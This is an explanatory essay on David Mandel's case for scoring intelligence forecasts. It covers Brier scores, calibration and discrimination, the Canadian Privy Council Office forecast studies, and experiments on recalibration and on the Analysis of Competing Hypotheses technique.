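# David R. Mandel's case for decision science and accuracy tracking in intelligence

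## Why Mandel wants intelligence agencies to score their forecasts

David R. Mandel is a Canadian psychologist who studies how people make judgments and decisions under uncertainty. He is a senior defence scientist at Defence Research and Development Canada, the research agency of the Canadian defence department, and an adjunct professor at York University in Toronto. Since the late 2000s he has applied his field, decision science, to the intelligence community, the government agencies that collect and assess information for national security decisions. His main proposal, accuracy tracking, is that agencies should routinely record their forecasts, check what happened and score the results. He also wants them to adopt only analytic methods that have passed a test. In 2023 he wrote about forecasts of risk from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people across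 most kinds of mental work.

Most of this research concerns strategic intelligence, which agencies write for heads of government, ministers and senior commanders on large questions, such as whether two hostile states will go to war this year. Forecasts make up a good part of these assessments. In a 2014 essay for Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, Mandel cites a point made half a century earlier by Sherman Kent, the CIA veteran often called the father of modern intelligence analysis. Kent held that most intelligence of substance is human judgment, and that the judgments that matter most to decision-makers are about the future. Mandel reproduces one forecast, with the names removed, that gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. That case alone can't show whether the analyst judged well, because an event with a one in ten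 chance sometimes happens. Only a record of many forecasts can show that.

### How the scoring works

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Write p for the stated probability and x for the outcome, with x = 1 if the event happened and x = 0 if it did not. Over N forecasts, the score is

B = (1/N) Σ (p − x)²

and lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever the world does. Squaring the gap makes confident errors expensive, and it also rewards candour. An analyst who believes that an event has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.21. By puffing the number up to 90%, the same analyst can expect 0.25.

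The score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the share of events that occur. Of all the events that a well-calibrated unit puts at 75%, about three in four happen. Discrimination is the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not. A forecaster can be well calibrated without this ability. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish rainy days from dry ones, so the forecasts don't help people decide when to carry an umbrella.

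An invented example shows how the two combine. Three forecasters face the same 200 questions, and half of the events happen. The first forecaster says 50% each time. The other two sort the questions into the same two piles of 100, and 90 events happen in one pile and 10 in the other. These two forecasters differ only in the probabilities they assign to the piles.

| What the forecaster says | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
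|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% for one pile, 10% for the other | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 70% for one pile, 30% for the other | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of events given that probability that occurred. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those shares and the overall share of events that occurred, 50%. The Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes (0.25 here) plus the calibration error minus the discrimination.

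The third forecaster is underconfident, giving probabilities closer to 50% than the record justifies. An agency that knew this could change every 70% to 90% and every 30% to 10%, which would lower the score from 0.13 to 0.09 without any new information. Forecasting researchers call this recalibration. It requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes, which most agencies don't have.

### Who needs the scores, and why agencies seldom keep them

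A minister who reads that a coup is "likely" can better decide how to respond if they know whether events that an intelligence unit calls likely happen nine times in ten or only six. Managers need the same figures to tell whether a new training course or a reorganisation improved forecasts. Analysts rarely get systematic feedback on their own forecasts, so they have little to learn from. Citizens also have an interest in accuracy because they pay for the work. Mandel's *Policy Options* essay put American spending on intelligence at tens of billions of dollars a year, and added that good foresight lets a government seize opportunities as well as avoid harm.

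Mandel made the financial case more sharply in 2018 with Philip Tetlock, the University of Pennsylvania psychologist known for scoring political experts' predictions. They argued that a tiny reduction in the chance of a trillion-dollar mistake would justify spending millions on research. Lowering that chance by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $100 million in expectation. No one has measured how scoring forecasts affects policy, so it is unclear whether it would produce such a reduction.

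Yet few agencies score their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, noted that nobody had made a concerted effort to study accuracy over a large set of intelligence assessments. One obstacle is that analysts mostly express probabilities in phrases such as "likely" or "a serious possibility", which can't be given a Brier score until someone assigns them numbers. Kent encountered this problem in 1951, when an American estimate described a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". He asked the colleagues who had approved the estimate what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

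A second obstacle is that someone has to go back months later, establish what happened and record it. Mandel is not surprised that organisations skip this slow clerical work. One exception was Alan Barnes, who directed a division of Middle East and Africa analysts in Canada's Privy Council Office. When he met Mandel, Barnes had already assigned a number to each verbal probability term and begun recording outcomes, and Mandel offered to do the statistics.

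Fear of the result is harder to document, though there are signs of something like it. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, a paper from the American research organisation MITRE, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman report that in their experience many in the intelligence community resist rigorous measurement of forecasts. These people prefer critical review, in which experienced readers judge the quality of the analysis. That preference need not come from fear, since a reviewer can credit sound reasoning behind a forecast that failed, which scoring does not allow. But a reviewer who knows the outcome may overrate or underrate the reasoning.

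### The trouble with learning from failures

Agencies examine their record after a disaster. Commissions studied the failure of American intelligence to prevent the attacks of September 2001, which was a miss, and then the false alarm that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when confident reports described weapons that did not exist. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe the frantic redesign of accountability systems that followed. They judge accountability to be "more mantra than panacea" and call the wider pattern accountability ping-pong.

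Suppose an agency issues a warning whenever it judges a threat to be more than 30% likely. After it misses one, critics ask why nobody put the evidence together, and the agency starts to warn at 10%. It now catches more real threats but also issues many more false alarms. When one of these leads to a serious mistake, new critics ask why nobody questioned the evidence, and the agency raises the threshold again. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the agency would have to get better at telling real threats from false ones, which changing the threshold doesn't achieve.

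A review of notable failures covers only the cases that went wrong. It leaves out the warnings and forecasts of no change that proved right, so nobody can use it to calculate how often the agency errs in either direction. Mandel and Tetlock worry about a similar overcorrection in training. Instructors warn analysts against overconfidence without first measuring whether they are overconfident, which probably leads analysts to move every probability towards 50%. In the Canadian forecasts, Mandel and Barnes found mainly underconfidence, the opposite of the bias that the standard warning is meant to correct.

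### From scorekeeping to a programme of testing

Scoring forecasts doesn't by itself correct the problems it reveals. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis With Decision Science* (2015), Mandeep Dhami, Mandel, Barbara Mellers and Tetlock review research on forecasting and communicating uncertainty. They first recommend that the intelligence community regularly measure its forecasting accuracy in numbers. They then describe two kinds of improvement. Some adjust the data, such as recalibrating forecasts after analysts have made them. Others involve selecting and training people and changing how managers build teams. They also argue that current procedures for communicating uncertainty rely on verbal probabilities and are ineffective, so agencies should improve the wording and explore using numbers wherever feasible.

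Three years later Mandel and Tetlock turned to the remedies that agencies already use, chiefly structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures taught to analysts to reduce bias. American law has required such techniques since 2004, and other countries have copied them. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), developed by the CIA officer Richards Heuer. The analyst lists evidence in rows and hypotheses in columns, then rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. Mandel and Tetlock object that nobody tells the analyst what "consistent" means. One analyst may take it as the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and another as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, which can be a very different number. Two careful analysts could therefore fill in the same matrix differently, and the technique would add noise (unsystematic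 disagreement between judges) while appearing standardized.

When members of an online forum suggested in 2010 that someone test the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) by experiment, Heuer doubted that a good test was feasible. He wrote that if an experiment did not copy agency practice exactly, he would "stick with my common sense judgment". Mandel calls this habit the goodness heuristic, in which people act as if an idea were good because it seems good on inspection. It is part of his case in the 2019 chapter "Can decision science improve intelligence analysis?" In his 2022 chapter "Intelligence, science, and the ignorance hypothesis", he considers ignorance as a possible reason for the neglect of science. Ignorance only partly explains Heuer's response, since he had read widely in psychology and still saw no need for the experiment.

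Mandel and Tetlock themselves say that much of their 2018 argument consists of hypotheses. Structured techniques might disrupt sound reasoning or create false confidence. That possibility is a reason to test the techniques, but only the tests can provide evidence of harm. Both men had also built careers on the kind of research they were recommending. Their practical advice does not depend on their harsher suspicions, though. They want agencies to bring in outside scientists with competing ideas, test the ideas against each other, try the best ones in real offices, and take the results seriously if a method fails there. They also want agencies to consider what they can do after analysts have finished, such as recalibrating probabilities and combining several people's probabilities into one forecast (aggregation).

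Mandel took the programme to NATO as editor of two volumes from a research task group called SAS-114, which studied how to assess and communicate uncertainty in intelligence so that it supports decisions. The first, in 2018, collects the proceedings of a workshop on communicating uncertainty, judging the quality of information and using structured techniques. The second, the final report of 2020, has chapters on professionals' views of analytic standards, the rating of sources, the information commanders say they need, the monitoring of forecasting skill and the vague terms that different countries use for probability and confidence. It also reprints the 2018 essay in which Mandel and Tetlock called for outside testing and routine monitoring. A preprint under review, "Promoting and evaluating intelligence assessment quality", takes what its subtitle calls a Meliorist perspective through an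 accountability lens. In debates about human judgment, a meliorist thinks that people reason imperfectly and can learn to do better.

### What intelligence professionals think of the standards

Analysts do not appear to reject the goal of accuracy. If they did, the programme would have little hope. In *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence*, Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin (2022) surveyed 108 intelligence professionals about Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American rules on analytic quality. The directive's nine tradecraft standards, listed in full in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, include expressing uncertainty properly, considering alternatives, arguing clearly and making accurate judgments. The survey used one scale for how strongly people endorsed the standards and another for how far they thought their own organisation complied.

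Respondents endorsed all the standards highly, and their answers fell into three statistical clusters. They supported the aims of intelligence more strongly than the means of achieving them. They also rated their organisations' compliance as high, which is odd given the lack of scorekeeping. Employees can see whether a report names its sources, but they cannot know whether their organisation "makes accurate judgments" without a record of outcomes. Mandel and colleagues also found that people who saw more compliance tended to be more satisfied with their jobs and more committed to their employers. This correlation does not show whether good standards make staff more contented or contented staff rate their employers more generously.

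### Objections

One fair objection is that much intelligence is not prediction. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, lists forming judgments, preparing forecasts and generating insights as analysts' three main functions. A judgment about the present, such as the 2007 American estimate that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme, can also carry a probability, and an agency can score it if the truth comes out, though that may take decades. But an explanation of why a regime behaves as it does may be the most valuable part of a report and contain nothing to score. Mandel does not ask for scores to replace everything else. In *Policy Options* he contrasts process accountability, which means judging analysts by whether they followed the approved steps, with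 outcome accountability, which means judging them by whether they were right, and he leaves the balance between the two to policy-makers.

Analysts might also game the scores by choosing easy questions. A forecast of a 1% chance that Switzerland will suffer a coup this year will almost certainly score 0.0001, and a few dozen like it would improve anyone's average. A unit can partly counter this by comparing each score with what a simple base rate would have earned on the same question. Swiss coups are so rare that the base rate would do about as well as the analyst, so the easy forecast would earn almost no credit. Barnes and Mandel also took their forecasts from a comprehensive set of the division's everyday reports, so no analyst picked them for the purpose, and noted how difficult and important each one was. But they could use only forecasts whose outcomes they could code without ambiguity,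 so an analyst worried about a bad score could still avoid one by writing something too vague to code. An agency would have to count the unscorable forecasts as well.

Most practitioners probably feel the complaint about false precision. Giving a government a 70% chance of survival suggests a measurement that nobody has made. But the two words Kent's colleagues used concealed estimates ranging from 20% to 80%, and numbers would at least have exposed the disagreement. An agency can also test whether its precision is justified by rounding its forecasts to coarser steps and scoring them again. If the score does not get worse, the finer numbers carried no information. Nor do ministers need to see the numbers for an agency to track its accuracy. Barnes's division used only words in its final reports and kept the numbers in its files to remind analysts what the words were supposed to mean.

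Warnings are harder to score because a government that acts on a forecast of attack may prevent the attack. The forecast then gets a bad score even though it was useful. An agency can flag such cases, but it will often have to guess whether the attack would have happened if the government hadn't acted.

### Whether any agency tracks accuracy now

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) is the most direct statement on current practice. It reports that most intelligence organisations do not proactively track their accuracy, and so do not know how accurate they are or in which direction they are biased. Canada is the known exception, through a research programme that lasted about a decade. Public documents from 2025 and 2026 do not show that any agency now routinely scores its finished assessments, though some may do so in secret.

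Britain has gone furthest in standardising the language of intelligence forecasts. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes the Probability Yardstick, a standard set of terms for probabilistic judgments, each of which stands for a range of percentages. This removes one obstacle to scoring, since the midpoint of each range could be used as the forecast, but scoring also requires a record of outcomes, which the Yardstick does not provide. British officials have also had a forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, which a press article from the covid-19 period, reposted on a Canadian military forum as *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*, describes as the largest in Europe. It was unclassified, so officials could log in from home, and their answers on Mozambique pointed to a greater jihadist threat than others in government had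 assumed. A tournament of this kind tests the people who choose to enter, on questions the organisers set, so it does not measure the accuracy of the assessments that reach ministers.

In the United States, accuracy is one of the nine standards, and interest in forecasting methods continues. Stebbins and colleagues want to align those methods more closely with structured analytic techniques, which they expect to improve analysts' judgments about the future. Mandel would want the techniques tested first.

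## What scored Canadian intelligence forecasts showed

The Canadian forecasts came from Alan Barnes's Middle East and Africa division in the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for the Privy Council Office and senior officials across the Canadian government. Mandel, Barnes and Richards first reported on 1,422 of these forecasts in *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts*. Mandel and Barnes's 2014 study covered 1,514 forecasts, from reports that the division's 15 analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011.

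### From report to score

A page of an intelligence report usually contains several judgments, many of which cannot be scored. The analysts sorted their own judgments by type, and their manager had the final say. About a quarter were explanations, such as why a government had acted as it did, and another 15% were conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely"). Mandel and Barnes excluded both kinds and kept the unconditional forecasts, counting any that were repeated within a report only once.

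| Stage | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numeric probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts analysed | 1,514 |

The analysts chose their probabilities from a nine-point scale: 0, 10, 25, 40, 50, 60, 75, 90 and 100%. The 372 forecasts without a number used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert into probabilities. A further 381 had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was loose and later events were ambiguous. The last 48 exclusions were 30 forecasts by teams and 18 with incomplete data.

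Two subject experts from outside the division determined what had happened. Each coded a separate share of the forecasts, and both coded the same 50 as a check, agreeing on 45 (90%). Random coding mistakes would make analysts look less accurate and more overconfident than they were, so such mistakes can't explain the division's good results. But a coder who gave analysts the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases could have made the division look more accurate than it was, and a check on 50 cases can't rule that out.

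The results reflect the office's collective work more than the performance of 15 individuals. One analyst normally drafted each forecast, often consulting colleagues and other officials before a manager reviewed it.

### What went into the score

The mean Brier score was 0.074, against 0.25 for constant answers of 50%. Because an average of this kind depends partly on which events a unit happens to face, Mandel and Barnes split it into variance (VI), discrimination (DI) and calibration error (CI):

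B = VI − DI + CI

VI = ō(1 − ō)

DI = (1/N) Σ Nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²

CI = (1/N) Σ Nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, ō is the share of all the events that happened, and k runs over the nine points of the scale. At each point, fₖ is the stated probability, Nₖ is the number of forecasts and ōₖ is the share of those events that happened. For the Canadian forecasts the sum was

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

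Variance depends only on the share of events that happened. It peaks at 0.25 when half of them happen, and a variance of 0.240 means that about 40% or about 60% did. A forecaster who knew that share in advance and gave it as the probability for every question would have scored 0.240.

The variance of 0.240 doesn't show that the questions were hard. A list of forecasts about Swiss coups would have a variance near zero, but only if they were all worded the same way. The division forecast that some things would happen and that others would not, and Mandel and Barnes scored the forecasts as written. One of their published examples gives a 90% chance that distrust will prevent two parties from forming a stronger alliance, which counts as an event that occurred if nothing changes. A unit could forecast only the status quo and still show a variance of 0.240, as long as it worded some forecasts positively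 and others negatively.

Discrimination can't exceed the variance, and the two are equal only if all the events at each point of the scale turn out the same way. The division's discrimination was 0.182 and the variance was 0.240, so the forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes. This means that knowing the probability an analyst chose removed most of the uncertainty about what would happen. Calibration error added only 0.016 to the score.

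By a cruder measure, 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right about 60% of the time. Mandel and Barnes also calculated the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of discrimination that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had been given a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. The division scored 0.940, which matches the 94% only by coincidence.

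### Senior analysts and harder questions

Senior analysts separated events from non-events better than junior ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.951 against 0.909. Senior analysts generally had more than four years in the secretariat. In Policy Options, Mandel takes the difference as a sign that experience improves forecasting. He may be right, but only seven of the 15 analysts were ever senior, and two of those seven also appear in the junior group because they became senior during the study. Much of the gap could come from a couple of gifted people or from weaker forecasters leaving before they became senior.

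The experts also rated each forecast as easier or harder, and as more or less important to policy. Discrimination was better for the easier forecasts (0.966, against 0.913 for the harder ones). It did not differ reliably with importance, or between forecasts for less than six months ahead and longer-range ones.

### Underconfidence

The forecasts' calibration errors came mostly from probabilities that were too close to 50%. The average shortfall in confidence was 7.6 percentage points, with a 99% confidence interval from 7.0 to 8.2. The real uncertainty is larger, because that interval treats the forecasts as independent when they came from 15 people writing about the same region. Even so, the forecasts were almost certainly underconfident overall.

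In the Canadian forecasts, the median shortfall in confidence was 10.6 points for harder questions and 4.4 for easier ones, whereas psychologists usually find that people are overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. The shortfall was also larger for more important questions, at 7.1 points against 4.4 for less important ones. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to accountability. Analysts have to defend their work to sceptical managers and officials, and they know how serious a mistake on an important question would be, so they hedge most on those questions. This explanation fits the data, though difficulty and importance together accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence. The limits of the probability scale may also contribute, since a 90% forecast can be underconfident by at most 10 points and a 75% forecast by up to 25.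 If analysts gave more 75% forecasts on harder questions, those questions had more room for underconfidence.

Mandel and Barnes point out that the analysts seldom gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, the range least informative to a minister. They argue that analysts who only wanted to play safe would have chosen that range often. But the count excludes 372 forecasts that used "could" or "might", and Mandel and Barnes themselves suppose that readers take such words to mean about fifty-fifty. Some analysts may therefore have played safe by using these words instead of numbers.

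They consider underconfidence less serious than overconfidence, because an underconfident analyst knows more than the forecast conveys, while an overconfident one is wrong more often than readers expect. Underconfidence is also easier to correct afterward.

### Correcting the forecasts by formula

To recalibrate the forecasts, Mandel and Barnes used a formula that pushes probabilities away from 50%:

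t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

The original forecast is f, the corrected one is t, and a sets the strength of the push. With a = 1 nothing changes. They tried values from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and 2.2 gave the smallest calibration error. For a forecast of 75%, 0.75 to the power 2.2 is about 0.531 and 0.25 to the power 2.2 is about 0.047, so

t = 0.531 / (0.531 + 0.047) ≈ 0.92

In terms of odds, the formula just raises the forecast to the power a. A forecast of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and 3 to the power 2.2 is about 11, so the corrected odds are about 11 to 1. A forecast of 50% does not change.

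Calibration error fell from 0.016 to 0.0018. Mandel and Barnes also report its square root, the typical gap between the stated probability and the share of events that happened, which shrank from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The formula leaves the forecasts in the same order and the same groups, so discrimination stays at 0.182 and the Brier score falls only to about 0.060. A formula of this kind can't correct the remaining error, which comes from events that the analysts failed to tell apart.

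A figure like 92% has no place on the division's nine-point scale, so Mandel and Barnes also tried moving each forecast to the scale point nearest its corrected value. Forecasts of 60% became 75%, 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%, with matching changes below 50%. The typical gap was 4.6 points, almost as good as with the exact formula. (In *Policy Options* Mandel illustrates the division's good calibration by saying that about 75% of the events given a 75% chance happened. The size of the correction suggests that the share was nearer 90%.)

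The convenient version causes a problem at the ends of the scale. The minister would see the forecast of a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war as a zero chance. Across hundreds of forecasts, this rounding barely affects the average, but a government might well prepare for a one in ten chance of war and ignore a zero chance. An agency that adopted the method would do better to add a point or two near each end of its scale.

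Mandel and Barnes also warn that a rule based on a small set of forecasts can fit chance patterns in that set, and that another agency shouldn't make its forecasts more extreme without first studying its own record. They chose 2.2 using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so new forecasts would probably improve somewhat less. Because they fitted only one number to 1,514 forecasts, the difference should be small, provided that the analysts' habits don't change. It is also debatable whether a corrected figure still represents anyone's belief.

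Readers may already be correcting the forecasts themselves. Suppose a minister has learned to read the unit's 75% as 92%. If the unit starts sending 92% without mentioning the change, the minister will read that as more than 99%. An agency that recalibrates its forecasts therefore has to tell its readers.

### Whether the selection or the topics flattered the analysts

The main analysis leaves out about a third of the unconditional forecasts, including the vaguest ones. Mandel and Barnes checked how much leaving these out mattered. When they put back the forecasts with unclear outcomes, coding a partial non-occurrence as 0.25, an unknown as 0.5 and a partial occurrence as 0.75, the Brier score rose to 0.090. In a separate check, they gave the forecasts without numbers a probability of 50%, and the score rose to 0.097.

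Both scores are still good, but the treatment of unclear outcomes is lenient. When an unclear outcome counts as 0.5, even a completely certain forecast receives a penalty of only 0.25, compared with 1 for a certain forecast that proves wrong. A rougher calculation gives all 801 missing forecasts the coin-toss score of 0.25, which raises the average for the full 2,315 to about 0.135. That is nearly twice the headline figure, though still much better than constant guessing.

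The larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports, and more of them were vague than in the earlier study. This time Mandel and Barnes translated verbal probabilities such as "likely" into numbers themselves. They could code 2,013 of the forecasts, which again showed very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. They could not code the other 1,609, or 44%, largely because the language was imprecise. Even when each of those was given a probability of 50%, the full set did much better than a variety of guessing strategies.

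In the follow-up, Mandel and Barnes also tested whether the analysts had scored well because their topics were easy. Key judgments, the conclusions highlighted at the start of a report, were as accurate as the other forecasts. Mandel and Barnes reasoned that analysts would be nearly certain about easy topics, so they separated forecasts of 5% or less and 95% or more from those in between. The near-certain forecasts discriminated less well than the others, and calibration did not differ. They concluded that easy topics were not the main reason for the good scores.

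This is useful evidence that the high average did not depend on a large number of safe forecasts. It is weaker evidence that the questions were hard, because underconfident analysts give a 75% chance to things that happen far more often than that. Some of the questions in the middle group may have been easy for anyone who followed the news. Testing this would have required putting the same questions to other people at the same time, or at least scoring a simple rule such as "nothing will change". Beating guesswork is a low bar for professionals with access to secrets. The American *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* compared the reports with a prediction market and found that the market was more accurate.

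### What reached the reader

All these scores measure the accuracy of the probabilities the analysts meant. A minister who read "almost certain" was not told that it stood for 90%. In 2021, Mandel and Irwin reviewed the whole Canadian project, ran new analyses on its data, and found that accuracy suffers substantially if readers rely on their own interpretations of such terms.

For example, suppose that 97% of the events an office calls "almost certain" happen. If a reader takes the phrase to mean 90%, as the office intends, the expected Brier score is 0.034. If the reader takes it to mean 75%, the expected error more than doubles, to 0.078, even though the analyst's work is the same.

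Mandel and Irwin therefore recommend numeric probabilities in the forecasts that readers receive. Related support comes from a much larger dataset. Zeckhauser (2017) and co-authors rounded the numbers in 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into broad categories like those that verbal probabilities express, and this consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Analysts may still need persuading, since Barnes found Canadian analysts reluctant to use numbers. According to *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018), this was partly because they thought the figures too hard to calculate.

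It is unclear how much the Canadian research cost, but it took considerable labour. Two experts coded nearly 2,000 outcomes for the 2014 paper alone, and its acknowledgements include four research assistants. A defence research programme and a federal science grant supported the work. It is also unclear whether the division kept tracking its accuracy after the researchers finished. In 2021, Mandel and Irwin were still urging intelligence organisations to adopt the practice.

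### The comparison with Tetlock's experts

The Canadian results looked especially good beside Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts. His best forecasters' predictions explained about 20% of the variance in outcomes, while the division's explained 76%, and his experts were overconfident. In *Policy Options*, Mandel wrote that the many differences between the studies made quick explanations of the gap unreliable. He distrusted both those who claimed the results as a victory for the intelligence community and those who explained them away.

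*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014), a commentary published with the Canadian paper, describes some of those differences. Tetlock's experts answered anonymously and did worst on long-range questions, often five years ahead or more. The Canadian analysts were accountable for their forecasts, 59% of which looked less than six months ahead and 96% less than a year. Mandel and Barnes found no effect of time frame within their own data, but such short time frames can't show how accurate forecasts are at five years. Tetlock and Mellers also made a closer comparison, with a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of American intelligence, in which they had led the winning group. Over similar time frames, their best teams had earned Brier scores similar to the Canadians'. The questions differed, so they call this support suggestive.

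Tetlock and Mellers worry mainly that there is no common scale for how difficult forecasting questions are. Weather is easier to forecast in Phoenix, where it seldom changes, than in St. Louis, so a better score in Phoenix doesn't show that the forecaster is better. More than half of the Canadian forecasts earned a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which is perfect or nearly perfect. The experts had classed 55% of the questions as harder, but Tetlock and Mellers ask what those questions were harder than.

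The experts also rated difficulty in retrospect, when a question that an analyst got wrong can easily seem hard. This could explain part of the gap in discrimination between easier and harder questions. It can't readily explain the greater underconfidence on harder questions, because moving the analysts' mistakes into that group would make their forecasts there look less underconfident.

Even a clear outcome can give a misleading picture of how good a forecast was. Tetlock and Mellers imagine a question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will clash fatally in the East China Sea by a certain date. If no clash occurs, a forecaster who gave it a high probability gets a bad score. Yet the two countries may have come so close that one nervous junior officer could have started a battle, or the battle may come a month later. Forecasters often say they were almost right or merely early, and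 a scorer has no sure way to tell when this is true.

The Brier score also penalises a missed war and a false alarm equally, although the two do not harm governments equally. An analyst could therefore miss a major war and still score well if their other forecasts were accurate. About 6% of the Canadian forecasts, roughly 90, were not on the correct side of 50%, and the averages don't show what those forecasts were about. The Arab uprisings spread through the division's region in 2011, the last year of the study. The public dataset from Mandel and Barnes lists each forecast's probability, outcome, difficulty and importance, but its description mentions neither dates nor countries, so outsiders can't use it to check how well the division forecast the uprisings.

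## Experiments on improving analysts' judgment

Agencies have put more effort into teaching analysts structured techniques such as ACH than into correcting their forecasts afterwards. In 2018 Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami published an experiment that compared the two approaches among analysts from a British intelligence organisation. Mandel and his colleagues have since tested calibration training and feedback.

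### How ACH ranks hypotheses

In the first three of ACH's eight steps, the analyst builds the matrix of evidence and hypotheses. The analyst then removes items that don't help distinguish the hypotheses, adds up the ratings, and checks whether the result depends on a few critical items. In the last two steps, the analyst reports the conclusion and names future events that would support or undermine it. Heuer designed the procedure to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or rely on evidence for a hypothesis one already favours.

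The adding up works in an unusual way. Ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), but only the negative ones count.

| Evidence | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | +2 | 0 |
| Item 2 | +2 | 0 |
| Item 3 | +2 | +1 |
| Item 4 | +2 | 0 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 |
| Inconsistency score | −2 | −1 |

ACH ranks B first because B has less evidence against it, although four of the five items strongly support A. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white". But a single report seldom rules out a claim such as "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon", so an analyst who ignores the supporting evidence discards useful information.

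An early guide, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Some evidence supported it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes a 2000 paper in which Robert Folker, an American Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that it had significant advantages. But few of the early experiments measured whether people who used ACH gave more accurate probabilities.

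### The test with British analysts

The 50 analysts in the 2018 experiment were mostly new to the job, with an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to take their scheduled half-day of ACH training first and then use the technique on the task. The other half worked however they liked and took the training afterwards.

The task was to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. Analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as that he was employed and used social media. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The correct probabilities therefore followed from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. For each tribe,

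P(tribe | facts) ∝ P(tribe) × P(fact 1 | tribe) × … × P(fact 12 | tribe)

and dividing the four results by their sum makes them add up to 100%. (This assumes that within a tribe the facts are independent of one another.)

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda (hostile) | 5% | 8% |
| Bango (friendly) | 20% | 15% |
| Conda (hostile) | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo (friendly) | 45% | 31% |

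The four probabilities should have summed to 100%, but their sum averaged 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the ACH group. When the researchers asked only whether the man was hostile or friendly, the two answers summed to almost exactly 100% in both groups. People give a possibility more total probability when they judge its parts separately, which psychologists call the unpacking effect.

The average error for each tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14), and so could the difference between the sums. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami write that analysts performed better without ACH, which is a stronger claim than their data support. ACH brought no visible gain in accuracy in the experiment. It also didn't help analysts rank the tribes correctly, which is what its defenders usually say it does.

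ACH did make analysts much better at rating how useful each fact was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the untrained group. But within the ACH group, analysts who rated the facts well gave hardly more accurate probabilities than those who rated them badly. This may be because ACH's scoring rule reduces each piece of evidence to 0, −1 or −2.

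### What the analysts did with the technique

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of the same 50 analysts, so their paper helps explain the first test of ACH but isn't a second test. Only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group ranked the tribes on inconsistent evidence alone, as the technique requires. Most also counted the supporting evidence, which was more sensible. Only three in the ACH group used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 in the untrained group. ACH has no step for using such base rates, which mattered a great deal in this task.

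ACH users were also less consistent. Nine of them reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix, whereas all 16 untrained analysts whose work could be checked this way were consistent. But ACH users were more likely to consider all 12 facts and far more likely to check how sensitive their conclusion was to their assumptions. Nine of 25 ACH users and eight of 24 untrained analysts named the right tribe, compared with about six in each group expected from guessing.

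For an agency deciding whether to pay for the half-day ACH course, the relevant result is what analysts do after taking it. A defender of ACH could still fairly object that the experiment tested the course and not the technique as Heuer designed it. Sixteen members of the untrained group also drew a matrix unprompted, 14 of them with the same layout as ACH, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether using a matrix is better than not using one.

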